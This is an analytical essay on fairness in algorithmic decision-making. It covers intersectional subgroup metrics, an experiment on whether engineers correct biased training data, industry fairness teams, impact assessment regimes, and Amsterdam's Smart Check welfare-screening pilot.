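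One objection to measuring fairness by comparing selection rates across intersectional groups is that it deals with attributes and ignores oppression. Kong imagines a company whose hiring model learns from 25 years of records. Asian women there were hardly ever promoted, and many left, so the model prefers white men. Equal selection rates would bring more Asian women into the company but would not improve their chances of promotion. This is a good reason to look beyond the model, but it doesn't justify leaving selection rates unequal.

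Kong also sees a dilemma over how many groups to compare. With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and most would contain nobody. Some researchers therefore check only groups that are large enough to analyse. Kong argues that this choice is arbitrary and excludes people whom discrimination has already made scarce in the data. Some people are missing from the categories altogether. An airport body scanner whose operator must choose "male" or "female" produces no error rate for non-binary travellers, however many pass through.

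The last objection is that equal rates may be unfair. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy programme and it admits a third of each group, it takes 10 white men and 1 Black woman, and the makeup of the discipline stays the same. Kong thinks the programme may need to admit Black women at a higher rate. Many people who accept the other two objections would reject this one, because it depends on whether an admissions decision should correct for disadvantages that arose elsewhere. The law may also limit such preferences, as EU law does in hiring.

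Ovalle and colleagues checked how far the field had adopted the narrow reading. They assessed 30 papers on AI and intersectionality, using three or four questions for each of Collins and Bilge's themes. They counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it addressed even one of that theme's questions.

| Theme | Share of the 30 papers |
|---|---|
| Complexity | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
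| Relationality | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

In Ovalle and colleagues' 2023 review, the share of papers counted as addressing relationality fell from 60 to 7 per cent when the papers had to answer three questions. The sample came from one Google Scholar search, and the review assessed what researchers wrote, which may differ from what their systems did. The narrow reading of intersectionality has not simply given way to a broader one since then. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections. Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup fairness, but they want researchers to explain where the groups' disadvantages come from and to work with the people concerned.

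### What subgroup metrics miss

Crenshaw described the experience of Black women as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". In 2025 Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether common subgroup metrics detect this interaction between racism and sexism. They measure it by taking the gap between women and men among Black applicants and subtracting the same gap among white applicants. If the two disadvantages simply add up, the result is zero.

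The employer described earlier can be compared with a second one, again with 100 applicants in each group:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Black women's impact ratio | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | −30 points |
| Second employer | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0.67 | 0 |

The impact ratio for Black women is the same in both rows, but the two employers need different remedies. The second could bring all four groups to 60 per cent by raising rates by 10 points for women and 10 points for Black applicants, with Black women receiving both increases. If the first employer closes its overall gaps in the same way, by adding 5 points for women and 5 for Black applicants, the overall rates become equal between men and women and between Black and white applicants. However, the rate for Black women is still only 50 per cent,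 compared with 65 per cent for Black men and white women.

Kanubala and Valera created artificial loan decisions with known amounts of each kind of bias and ran several published metrics on them. The metrics detected differences between subgroups but responded more strongly to disadvantages that add up than to pure interactions. An auditor who wants to know which kind is present therefore has to calculate the interaction separately. The test used only two attributes and artificial data, so it does not show how common pure interactions are in real decisions.

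### Ninety-six groups

Even a short list of attributes divides people into many subgroups. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability statuses make 2 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 96 subgroups. An employer with 10,000 applicants would have about 104 in each subgroup if they were spread evenly.

By the earlier sample-size formula, comparing two such cells would reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more. Detecting gaps of five points would take about 150,000 applicants in total. Testing so many cells, each at the usual 5 per cent level, would also produce about five false alarms on average, even if the system treated everyone alike.

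Real applicants are spread unevenly. If 5 per cent of them are disabled and an ethnic group makes up 1 per cent, each age band would contain, on average, fewer than one disabled woman from that group.

This problem arose in court before it arose with algorithms. Crenshaw describes a case, decided on appeal in 1983, in which a Black woman named Moore accused Hughes Helicopters of discriminating in promotions. The courts would not let her represent all the company's women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so she had to rely on figures for Black women alone. Promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought the number in that role up to the expected level, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

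Statisticians can estimate the rate for a small group partly from data on larger ones, for example by using data on white women and Black men to help estimate the rate for Black women. This makes the estimate more stable, but it assumes that the larger groups' treatment predicts the small group's. That assumption would have failed at General Motors. An employer that ignores small groups may overlook the people it treats worst. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) treat small groups as a moral problem as well as a statistical one.

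Subgroup checks are still useful. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* acknowledges that neglecting small groups is a weakness of the technical approach, but argues that it is worth evaluating every subgroup that can be evaluated. Model-level repairs can help groups that are large enough to measure. In the synthetic experiments of *FairSelect*, methods aimed at particular subgroups generally narrowed the intended gaps, and combinations of methods did better on average. For groups too small to measure, an organisation needs other evidence, such as interviews and complaints, and a way to act on it.

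### Five themes for a development team

*Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn the broader approach into steps for developers. The researchers collected all 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality at two leading conferences on AI and society up to 2023. They extracted 206 recommendations from the 63 papers that engaged with the broader approach, then grouped these into 17 clusters and five themes. An employer planning to screen applicants with a model could apply the recommendations as follows.

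*Collaboration* starts before any technical work. The data scientists use their central position to insist that managers bring in other people, such as an employment lawyer, a social scientist and a recruiter. Team members spend their first meetings explaining terms to one another, without having to define the problem by the end of the day. For a hiring model, they might discover that they disagree about what "qualified" means. The team records the terms and ways of working it has agreed on, and the reservations of anyone whose view did not prevail.

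*Position and reflection* also begins at the start of the project. The team writes a positionality statement, which briefly describes its members' backgrounds, the perspectives they bring and the perspectives the team lacks. If the team includes women, it asks whether they are all from the most privileged group of women. Members revisit the statement at each important decision, such as which social categories to record, and log the options, the differing opinions and their choice.

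*Community and participation* means involving people the system might harm before its goal is settled. The employer might approach organisations of disabled or migrant jobseekers, explain what the model can do, pay them for their time and agree in writing how much control they have over the results. After launch, the people affected need a safe way to complain. Vethman and colleagues cite research on users of instant-loan apps in India, who could be shamed or disadvantaged if they complained alone. A collective, anonymous channel suited them better. This work would produce a written agreement and, later, a file of complaints and responses.

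Under *power and social context*, the team and these communities discuss who started the project, who gains from it, who may be harmed and who has a say. They do this early enough to change the project's goal, and repeat it as circumstances change. The researchers' example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Developers might try to even out its errors, while advocates for the people it scores have asked for fewer prisons and better ways to contest decisions. The discussion could produce a written narrative of roles and interests or a formal impact assessment.

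*Data and metrics* come last. The team adds interviews and focus groups to its numbers, and documents what the data and model are for, what their limits are and whom their errors could hurt. It also asks whether AI suits the problem at all, which Vethman and colleagues call the "zero question". If an employer's real problem is that few disabled people apply, no method of ranking applicants would help much. This question comes too late in the sequence, since the employer may have already signed a contract with a vendor. It would be better to ask it at the first meeting and record the answer, along with the alternatives the team considered.

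### How practitioners reacted

Vethman and colleagues discussed drafts of the advice with 27 people at a Dutch research institute, 22 in person and 5 online. They included data scientists, project managers and a human rights lawyer. After an introduction to intersectionality, small groups each discussed two of the themes and possible actions for each. A survey then asked how important participants found intersectionality, whether they understood it, whether the material made them feel attacked, and whether the recommendations were practical enough.

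The first of two main barriers participants described was their workplace. They doubted that developers could question a project's goal or propose a non-AI solution, because some funding is available only for AI and clients often value numbers above interviews. One said that most projects in their career had involved doing as much as possible with the available data, without asking whether the analysis would give a meaningful answer.

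The other barrier was fear of not knowing enough. Participants wanted to do the work perfectly and preferred a checklist whose steps they knew in advance. One asked how anybody could check so many intersections. Another asked what being a white, straight man meant for doing research on bias. But participants thought the recommendations would help them make the case for consultation to managers and funders, who like projects that are well received.

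The researchers acknowledge that the participants all worked at the same institute and had chosen to attend, so were probably more sympathetic than most developers. They argue that motivated people are also the most likely to use the advice. They add that all the recommendations came from academic papers at two conferences, and that they had not checked their versions against the priorities of activists or people harmed by AI.

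A larger limitation is that the exercise tested only whether practitioners found the advice understandable and usable. It did not compare teams that followed the advice with teams that did not, or measure what happened to the people subject to their systems. A team could complete every step above and still shortlist Black women at 0.67 times the highest rate.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly call the broader approach vague, because two teams could both claim to have "engaged with power" after doing quite different things. Mirsch and colleagues, who propose ten principles of their own, defend this openness. They argue that intersectionality has spread successfully across fields because it has no fixed definition, and that a checklist would repeat the mistake of reducing it to a formula. This defence is reasonable for a theory but weaker for advice to employers, who need to know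 whether they have followed it.

Parts of the approach can be made exact, however. One of the ten principles is to examine privilege as well as disadvantage, which an employer could do by counting both the unqualified men a model recommends and the qualified women it rejects. *Invisible Inequalities* (Mirsch, Strube and Leicht-Scholten, 2025) applies the broader approach to three cases in educational AI to illustrate how metrics can overlook students' social circumstances. Case studies like these can help a team decide what to look for, but they can't establish how much difference this will make.

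Objections about cost are harder to answer, because paying participants, holding extra meetings and keeping records all take money. Mirsch and colleagues accept that their principles are often complex and costly to implement, and call for feasibility studies. Vethman and colleagues suggest starting small, by inviting one outsider, writing the statement and contacting a few civil society groups. Starting this way costs little, but a few token meetings may change nothing.

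The approach also lacks a rule for when to stop consulting people. Kong's dilemma about subgroups applies here too, since any community has smaller ones within it. Mirsch and colleagues would begin with the people whose disadvantages are least visible in that setting. They also say that nobody should rank forms of oppression, yet a team with time for six interviews has to put some groups ahead of others. They could reply that choosing where to begin does not imply that one group's suffering matters more. The team still needs a practical limit, such as stopping when new interviews no longer raise new problems.

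Mirsch and colleagues are more definite about whether to use a system at all. They regard not deploying it as a necessary option when the expected harm comes mainly from social conditions that the system cannot remedy, or when reducing the harm requires knowledge or resources that a technical project cannot supply. Applied strictly, this could rule out many hiring tools, because most labour markets are unequal. But the recruiters who would otherwise decide work in the same labour market, so their decisions may reflect the same inequalities.

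The deepest disagreement is over the political aim of AI projects. Vethman and colleagues want these projects to pursue social justice. Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, they understand this as a shared responsibility to change processes that leave large groups dominated or deprived. An employer may think its only duty is to treat applicants alike. Supporters of the intersectional approach reply that the ordinary way of working isn't neutral either, because somebody already chose the categories, the target and the acceptable errors. They are right about that, but it doesn't make their own aim correct, and a public body that adopted it would need to defend the choice to people who disagree. Much of the advice doesn't depend on settling this disagreement. Even an employer who wants only to treat applicants alike has good reason to check results for combined groups where these are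 large enough, and to give rejected applicants a safe way to complain.

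## Changing who builds the system and how they are trained

The five themes for development teams, like most advice to organisations, are based on the idea that different or better-trained people would build a fairer system. Suppose a hiring model learns from the records of a firm's current staff, few of whom have ever taken a career break. An engineer who once stopped work to raise children, or who learned about unrepresentative data on a course, may notice that the model marks down applicants with gaps in their CVs. For this to help applicants, the engineer must also know how to correct the model, and somebody must have the time and authority to delay its release until the correction works. Firms recruit more varied teams and run training so that staff are better able to notice and correct such problems, and they create internal ethics roles so that somebody is responsible for acting on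 them.

### An experiment with about 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, used a randomised experiment to test whether engineers notice and correct bias. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict adults' mathematics scores from the kind of personal details found on a job application, then ran it on 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions in total. The data came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's true score. They also gave the programs pairs of candidates identical except for sex, to see whether the prediction changed.

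Most of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers whom the researchers hired online. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative of women | None | Baseline |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less bias, and the main improvement in the experiment |
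| Reminder | Same as control | A non-technical note that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly from less erratic predictions |
| Reminder and guidance | Same as control | The same note and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting unrepresentative samples | Less bias among those who understood the paper, but worse programs overall than with the reminder alone |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), who registered the design under the same title, called the control group's data a "dataset of convenience" that matched stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. They also randomly varied the incentives within every group. Some students needed higher accuracy to pass than others, and some earned more extra credit for the same improvement.

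Better data helped most because a program can learn only from the people in its sample. Suppose half of all women score 300 and half score 200, for an average of 250. If a sample includes every low scorer but only one in five high scorers, the women in it average 217. Even a skilled, well-meaning engineer who fits these data perfectly will underrate women by 33 points on average.

Engineers with better data also spent more hours on the task and responded more to the incentives, probably because an extra hour achieves more with good data. Cowgill and colleagues attribute one-third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort. A laboratory test that trained one fixed program on both datasets would not have measured that third. The four-page workshop paper gives no other effect size and refers readers to a longer manuscript for full results, so it supports a ranking of the four conditions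 but not an estimate of how much bias each one removes. Better data, the most effective intervention, is a model-level one, although an organisation still has to decide to pay for it.

### Why the reminder and the guidance did less

A program can make two kinds of error. It can underrate women consistently, or it can be erratic, rating one woman too high and the next too low. Statisticians call the first bias and the second variance, and the average squared error is

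bias² + variance.

If a program underrates women by 5 points on average and its errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 12, the average squared error for women is 25 + 144 = 169. Reducing the standard deviation to 9 lowers the total to 25 + 81 = 106, but the program still underrates women by 5 points. The reminder improved accuracy mainly by reducing this variation. An employer who judged the reminder by accuracy alone would wrongly conclude that it had made the programs fairer.

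The guidance explained how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. One standard method gives more weight to the kinds of people the sample has too few of. In the example above, counting each high-scoring woman five times would bring the women's average back to 250. But the engineer has to work out who is missing and by how much, and the wrong weights can add new errors.

Engineers who understood the guidance reduced bias, but most engineers did not follow it. When Cowgill and Dell'Acqua registered the trial, they wrote that programmers might not understand the techniques, ignore them or implement them incorrectly. The published results do not separate these explanations, and each would call for a different remedy: clearer teaching, stronger incentives, or software that applies the correction automatically. The effect of clearer teaching is also uncertain, because the trial did not randomise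 who understood the guidance, and those who did may already have been better programmers.

### The engineers' own backgrounds

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs, or that engineers who showed less implicit bias about gender and careers on a psychological test did. One plausible reason is that everyone in the three groups with flawed data faced the same technical problem, and an engineer who knows from experience that people underestimate women cannot work out from that which women are missing from the data.

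The 8.2 million predictions make this result look more precise than it is, because the comparison is between engineers. About 116 of the 400 engineers (29 per cent) were women. With the usual significance level and power, comparing them with the 284 men could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations or more in how biased their programs were. Only about 20 engineers (5 per cent) were Black or Latino, so a difference between them and the other engineers would have to exceed 0.6 standard deviations to be reliably detected. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large advantage for female programmers in this task, but it provides very little evidence about Black programmers.

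Averaging the predictions of men's and women's programs still helped. A man's and a woman's program tended to share fewer mistakes than two men's programs did, so averaging cancelled more of the error. If two programs are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. For example, if each program's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging reduces it to 9.5 points when the correlation is 0.8 and to 8.4 points when it is 0.4.

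This argument is about accuracy, and averaging improves fairness only where the two programs have different biases. If both underrate women by 5 points, so does their average. The registration also doesn't include averaging, so the result is best treated as exploratory. The researchers averaged finished programs that people had written alone, whereas a team at a firm usually builds one model together. The experiment did not test whether a woman on such a team would persuade her colleagues to fix a problem or be overruled.

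These distinctions are easy to miss. VentureBeat misinterpreted the experiment's findings and had to correct the headline and text of its report. The corrected version still says that reminders could reduce bias somewhat.

### From a homework task to a firm

Because the experiment was randomised, it is good evidence about what changes an individual programmer's work. It is weaker evidence about discrimination in a deployed system, since no recruiter acted on the predictions and so nobody gained or lost a job because of them. The engineers also had no say in what to predict. In a firm, a more varied team might contribute most by objecting that mathematics scores are a poor measure of who can do the job.

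The incentives also differed from those many engineers face at work. The researchers graded every program on a representative sample, so an engineer who removed bias could expect a better mark. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua argue that this resembles many real uses, in which firms train a model on convenient data and then apply it to a wider population. But an employer rarely finds out how well rejected applicants would have performed. If it tests the model on the flawed records it was trained on, a model that scores women too low can look accurate. Engineers in the experiment had a stronger reason to correct bias than many engineers at work, which makes their failure to use the guidance more discouraging.

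Few researchers have run comparable trials since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two used controlled experiments.

### Training and responsibility in other workplaces

Sociologists have studied ordinary workplace diversity measures for much longer. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) uses federal workforce records and a survey to compare the diversity measures adopted by 708 private US workplaces with changes in the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity evaluations of managers did the least to increase these shares, while mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest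 gains followed when employers made particular people responsible for progress, for example by appointing a diversity committee or full-time staff. Training and the other measures also worked better in these workplaces.

The measures did not help all women equally. Mentoring particularly helped Black women, while networking mainly helped white women.

The study was observational, and employers that appoint a diversity committee may already be more determined to change. Still, its low estimate of training's effect fits the experimental literature. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 418 experiments and found that about three-quarters tested brief, light-touch interventions whose long-term effects were unclear. It also found signs that publication bias had exaggerated the reported benefits.

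One explanation is that training usually stops too early. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) uses a four-step account of bias correction, in which people must be aware of a bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and adjust their responses. The paper describes a company that gave employees lectures and an implicit bias test to counter gender stereotypes. Their attitudes and awareness improved, but their decisions did not become less biased. The paper attributes this to nobody having shown them how to adjust. Similarly, the reminder in Cowgill and colleagues' study made engineers aware of the problem, but most of those who also received instructions for the adjustment did not follow them.

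Raising awareness of algorithmic bias can make discrimination worse. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly showed business decision-makers different arguments about AI fairness. Arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led managers to abandon AI for manual review, even when the AI lowered gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared AI with the existing process had the opposite effect. A course that emphasises the failures of algorithms but omits those of recruiters could therefore increase discrimination.

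It is uncertain how far the older workplace evidence applies to AI teams. Kalev and colleagues measured who became a manager, which employers controlled fairly directly. An AI team's work affects people outside the firm, often through a client's staff and rules, so a more diverse team is not itself the outcome that matters. The finding about responsibility is the most promising one to apply because it concerns whether anyone follows through, although a firm can give people a title without the power to change a product.

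### Fairness teams and their authority

Interview studies show what power such people have, but they record practice, not outcomes.

Deng and colleagues found that practice has become more formal. In studies from 2019 to 2022, fairness testing usually depended on individual advocates or followed a public incident. Since 2023, more practitioners have described dedicated roles, established testing procedures and oversight boards. Some leading firms now check that AI tools meet set risk thresholds before deploying them. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that even people with responsible-AI duties often lacked enough expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

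Practitioners can lack basic knowledge about fairness. In an earlier study by Deng (2022), some tried to remove bias by simply deleting sex from the data. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that many applied every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to try to justify a model as fair. An untrained team can therefore use such tools to defend a model that may not be fair.

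*Fairness Practices in Industry* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest picture of who could insist on a change. It draws on 2022 interviews with 11 machine learning practitioners at seven large technology companies, all of whom built recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or jobs a user sees. Every company had a fairness team, though the name varied. These teams typically gave feedback once a model was already being tested with real users, and their comments sometimes referred to an earlier version of the system. Most of the practitioners could decide for themselves whether to act on the feedback.

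The legal team had more power. It decided which user data the practitioners could collect, and one practitioner said, "If they said no, then it is a clear No". The practitioners also found the legal team's rules easier to follow, and some wanted equally clear guidance from the fairness team. But the legal team's restrictions could also make fairness harder to measure. Seven of the 11 practitioners said they did not receive sensitive information such as race and gender, which an engineer needs to directly calculate an impact ratio for those groups.

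Fairness work also competed with product goals for time. Nine of the 11 spent roughly 5 per cent of their working time on reducing bias, and the other two spent up to 10 per cent. They took turns being on call for service interruptions but did not treat unfairness as that kind of emergency. One wanted more time for reducing bias but accepted the allocation because improving the metrics the organisation considered important brought "more impact".

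*An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar constraint from inside LinkedIn. To win a product team's support, people proposing a fairness intervention typically have to show that the model still performs adequately. The paper adds that a central responsible-AI team can set consistent principles and build shared tools, but has difficulty tailoring solutions to each product. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), the nine practitioners interviewed also described pressure to put speed ahead of ethical reflection, and many said that enforcement of ethical standards was limited.

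Even an influential team may not last. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews across eight technology companies, describes AI ethics teams as new and small, with contractors and volunteers doing a significant part of the work. Such teams had gone through recurring layoffs over the previous three years. Lenders' fair lending teams, which work under legal duties, may be more secure.

### What checklists change

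A checklist is a cheaper way to assign responsibility, because it tells the people already building a model what to consider. Early studies found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. Deng and colleagues report that by 2024 Madaio and colleagues had observed data scientists and product managers rewriting the items to suit their own products and adding them to their existing tools. Some companies had made checklists mandatory, and some counted good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

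These changes affect what people discuss and write down, and a written record can help a later team understand why a model works as it does. Half of the practitioners Yan and colleagues interviewed had trouble reusing their company's earlier bias metrics, partly because nobody had documented the context. But one of them said checklists made them "somehow more confident" in their decisions, and people can become more confident in bad decisions as well as good ones.

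A company could test whether a fairness team's authority affects outcomes for users by giving the team a veto over a randomly chosen half of its products and comparing the two halves. With ten products in each half, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 1.25 between-product standard deviations or more, which is very large, so several companies would probably have to pool their results.

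## Impact assessments and participation by affected people

A fairness team can catch only the problems it thinks to look for, and it often sees a product after others have settled its purpose. An *impact assessment* is meant to identify problems earlier. It is a structured account of whom a system may harm and what the organisation will do about it, usually written before deployment. Participation gives the people affected some say in how the system works or whether anyone uses it. Amsterdam's experience is unusually informative because the city tried both on a model for screening welfare applications and then measured the results.

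### How an impact assessment works

The organisation that wants the system normally assesses it. Its staff describe the decision, the data and the people affected, then list what could go wrong and the precautions they will take. The precautions can include a way to get wrong decisions corrected in time, which Weerts (2026) lists in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* as one of the factors that affect the risk of discrimination. A senior official signs the assessment, and an outside body may receive a copy.

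Canada's federal government has required assessments since 2019. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers place a system at one of four impact levels. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points has 15 per cent deducted from its risk score. This deduction would move a system with a 55 per cent risk score from Level III, where a person must make the final decision, to Level II, where the decision may be fully automated. A department can therefore qualify for less strict requirements by describing its precautions without showing that they work.

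Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme must complete the assessment and publish it before the system goes into production. Systems in test environments are exempt. According to the Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, a Level IV system also needs specific authority from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a press report that the only assessment submitted so far was from the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024, users of the assessment included the employment, transport and veterans' departments and the federal police, according to World Privacy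 Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

The Dutch fundamental rights assessment (IAMA) is a guided discussion that produces no score. Managers, lawyers, data scientists and specialists in the field discuss why they want an algorithm, what data it needs and how staff will use its output. They then identify the fundamental rights at stake and ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. Amnesty International (2023) found that none of the safeguards the Dutch government had introduced since the childcare benefits scandal was binding.

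Article 27 of the EU AI Act will make an impact assessment compulsory for many high-risk systems, though not before December 2027. The organisation using the system must describe how and how often it will do so, which groups the system may affect, the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harms occur. It must notify a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but need not wait for approval. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but the article does not require it.

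| | Canada | Dutch IAMA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | The federal department responsible | A mixed team at the public body | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Form | Scored questionnaire | Discussion with written answers | Written description, with an official template |
| Who reads it | Officials and the public | The body's own managers | The market surveillance authority |
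| What it can block | Level IV systems without Treasury Board authority | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself |

Even a thorough assessment achieves little if nobody acts on it. In December 2025 the city of Utrecht's audit office, Rekenkamer Utrecht, reported in *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* that staff applied the city's guidelines inconsistently and mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks of algorithms. It recommended making the city's ethics assessments less optional.

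### From consultation to veto

In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation as rungs on a ladder, by how much power each gives citizens. On the lower rungs, officials inform people of a decision or ask for opinions that officials can ignore. Higher up, citizens share decisions with officials, and at the top they control the programme. For a welfare algorithm, consultation might mean a meeting where claimants comment on a finished design, while a veto would let them stop the project.

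*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that gave participants substantial influence over an algorithm. A Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, had to decide which organisation should receive each donation of surplus food. Nearby recipients were convenient for the volunteer drivers, but others served poorer areas. Participants included donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. They compared pairs of possible recipients, and software learned a model of each person's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their own rules. For each new donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system counted these rankings as votes.

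A Borda count combined the votes. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose three models rank the recipients A, C, B and two rank them C, B, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 2 and C gets 7, so C receives the food, although most models put A first. The method favours a choice that most people find acceptable. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count and gave the charity's staff the most weight.

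Lee and colleagues reported that the algorithm distributed donations more fairly than the charity had, but they compared the two by replaying old donations rather than randomly assigning new ones to each method. The replay also cannot separate the effect of participation from the effect of using an algorithm. That would require a second algorithm that experts had designed without participants.

More recent work often involves people who speak for those affected. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, worked with Kiva, a non-profit whose website recommends small loans for the public to fund. In workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, nine Kiva employees helped devise fairness measures for the recommendations. The researchers chose employees because they understand the trade-offs and will decide what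 Kiva does next. Both are good reasons, but the borrowers who stand to lose funding did not take part.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers already read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to do the first screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

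The most detailed account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms to which the city gave documents and several versions of the model. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual characteristics.

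The city's other safeguards were extensive. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check, lists a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment, the IAMA and an information security check. The city trained staff and told them not to trust the model too much. If the model flagged an application, one employee would check whether it needed investigation, another would investigate and a third would decide. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

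City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council in late 2021 and met it twice more. This advisory body had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to a summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to year of birth and other variables as discriminatory, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, and pointed out in its letter that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

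The developers removed age and some other variables, which addressed the council's objection to particular data, but they continued with the project despite the council's objection to profiling claimants.

### How the city measured and corrected bias

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city used the *false positive share*, the proportion of each group that was wrongly flagged. It chose this metric to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

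The choice mattered, as figures for the first model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show:

| Metric | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
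| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

In the first three rows, the model treats other nationals worse than Dutch nationals. In the last row Dutch nationals do worse, because a flag against them was more often wrong. The metrics give different results because the city's labels marked about 60 per cent of the other nationals in these data as needing investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. The labels were uncertain because they came from past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly subjective.

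On the city's chosen metric, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

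The developers then reweighted the training data, a model-level intervention. Among past applicants with non-Western nationalities, they gave less weight to those who had needed investigation and more to those who had not. They did the reverse for applicants with Western nationalities. For example, if 60 of 100 non-Western applicants had needed investigation, weighting those 60 at 0.8 and the other 40 at 1.2 would give each group a total weight of 48.

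In the city's tests, reweighting almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals. But the city had not tried to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal rates of wrongful flags across nationalities could hide unfairness to migrant women.

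### What the pilot showed

During a pilot of a few months in 2023, the reweighted model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and investigations now had consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' analysis, the city investigated more people than before, and its investigations were barely more likely to find a problem. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, reversing the first model's bias.

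One fairly clear cause of the extra investigations is the training data. More than half the cases in it had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they screened. The model therefore scored too many applicants above the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher cut-off could have fixed this, but has no equally simple explanation for the change in bias.

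Chance could explain part of the 22 per cent difference. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of the women. With 800 people of each sex, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. The pilot was therefore too small to establish a bias of this size unless wrongful flags were much more common than assumed here.

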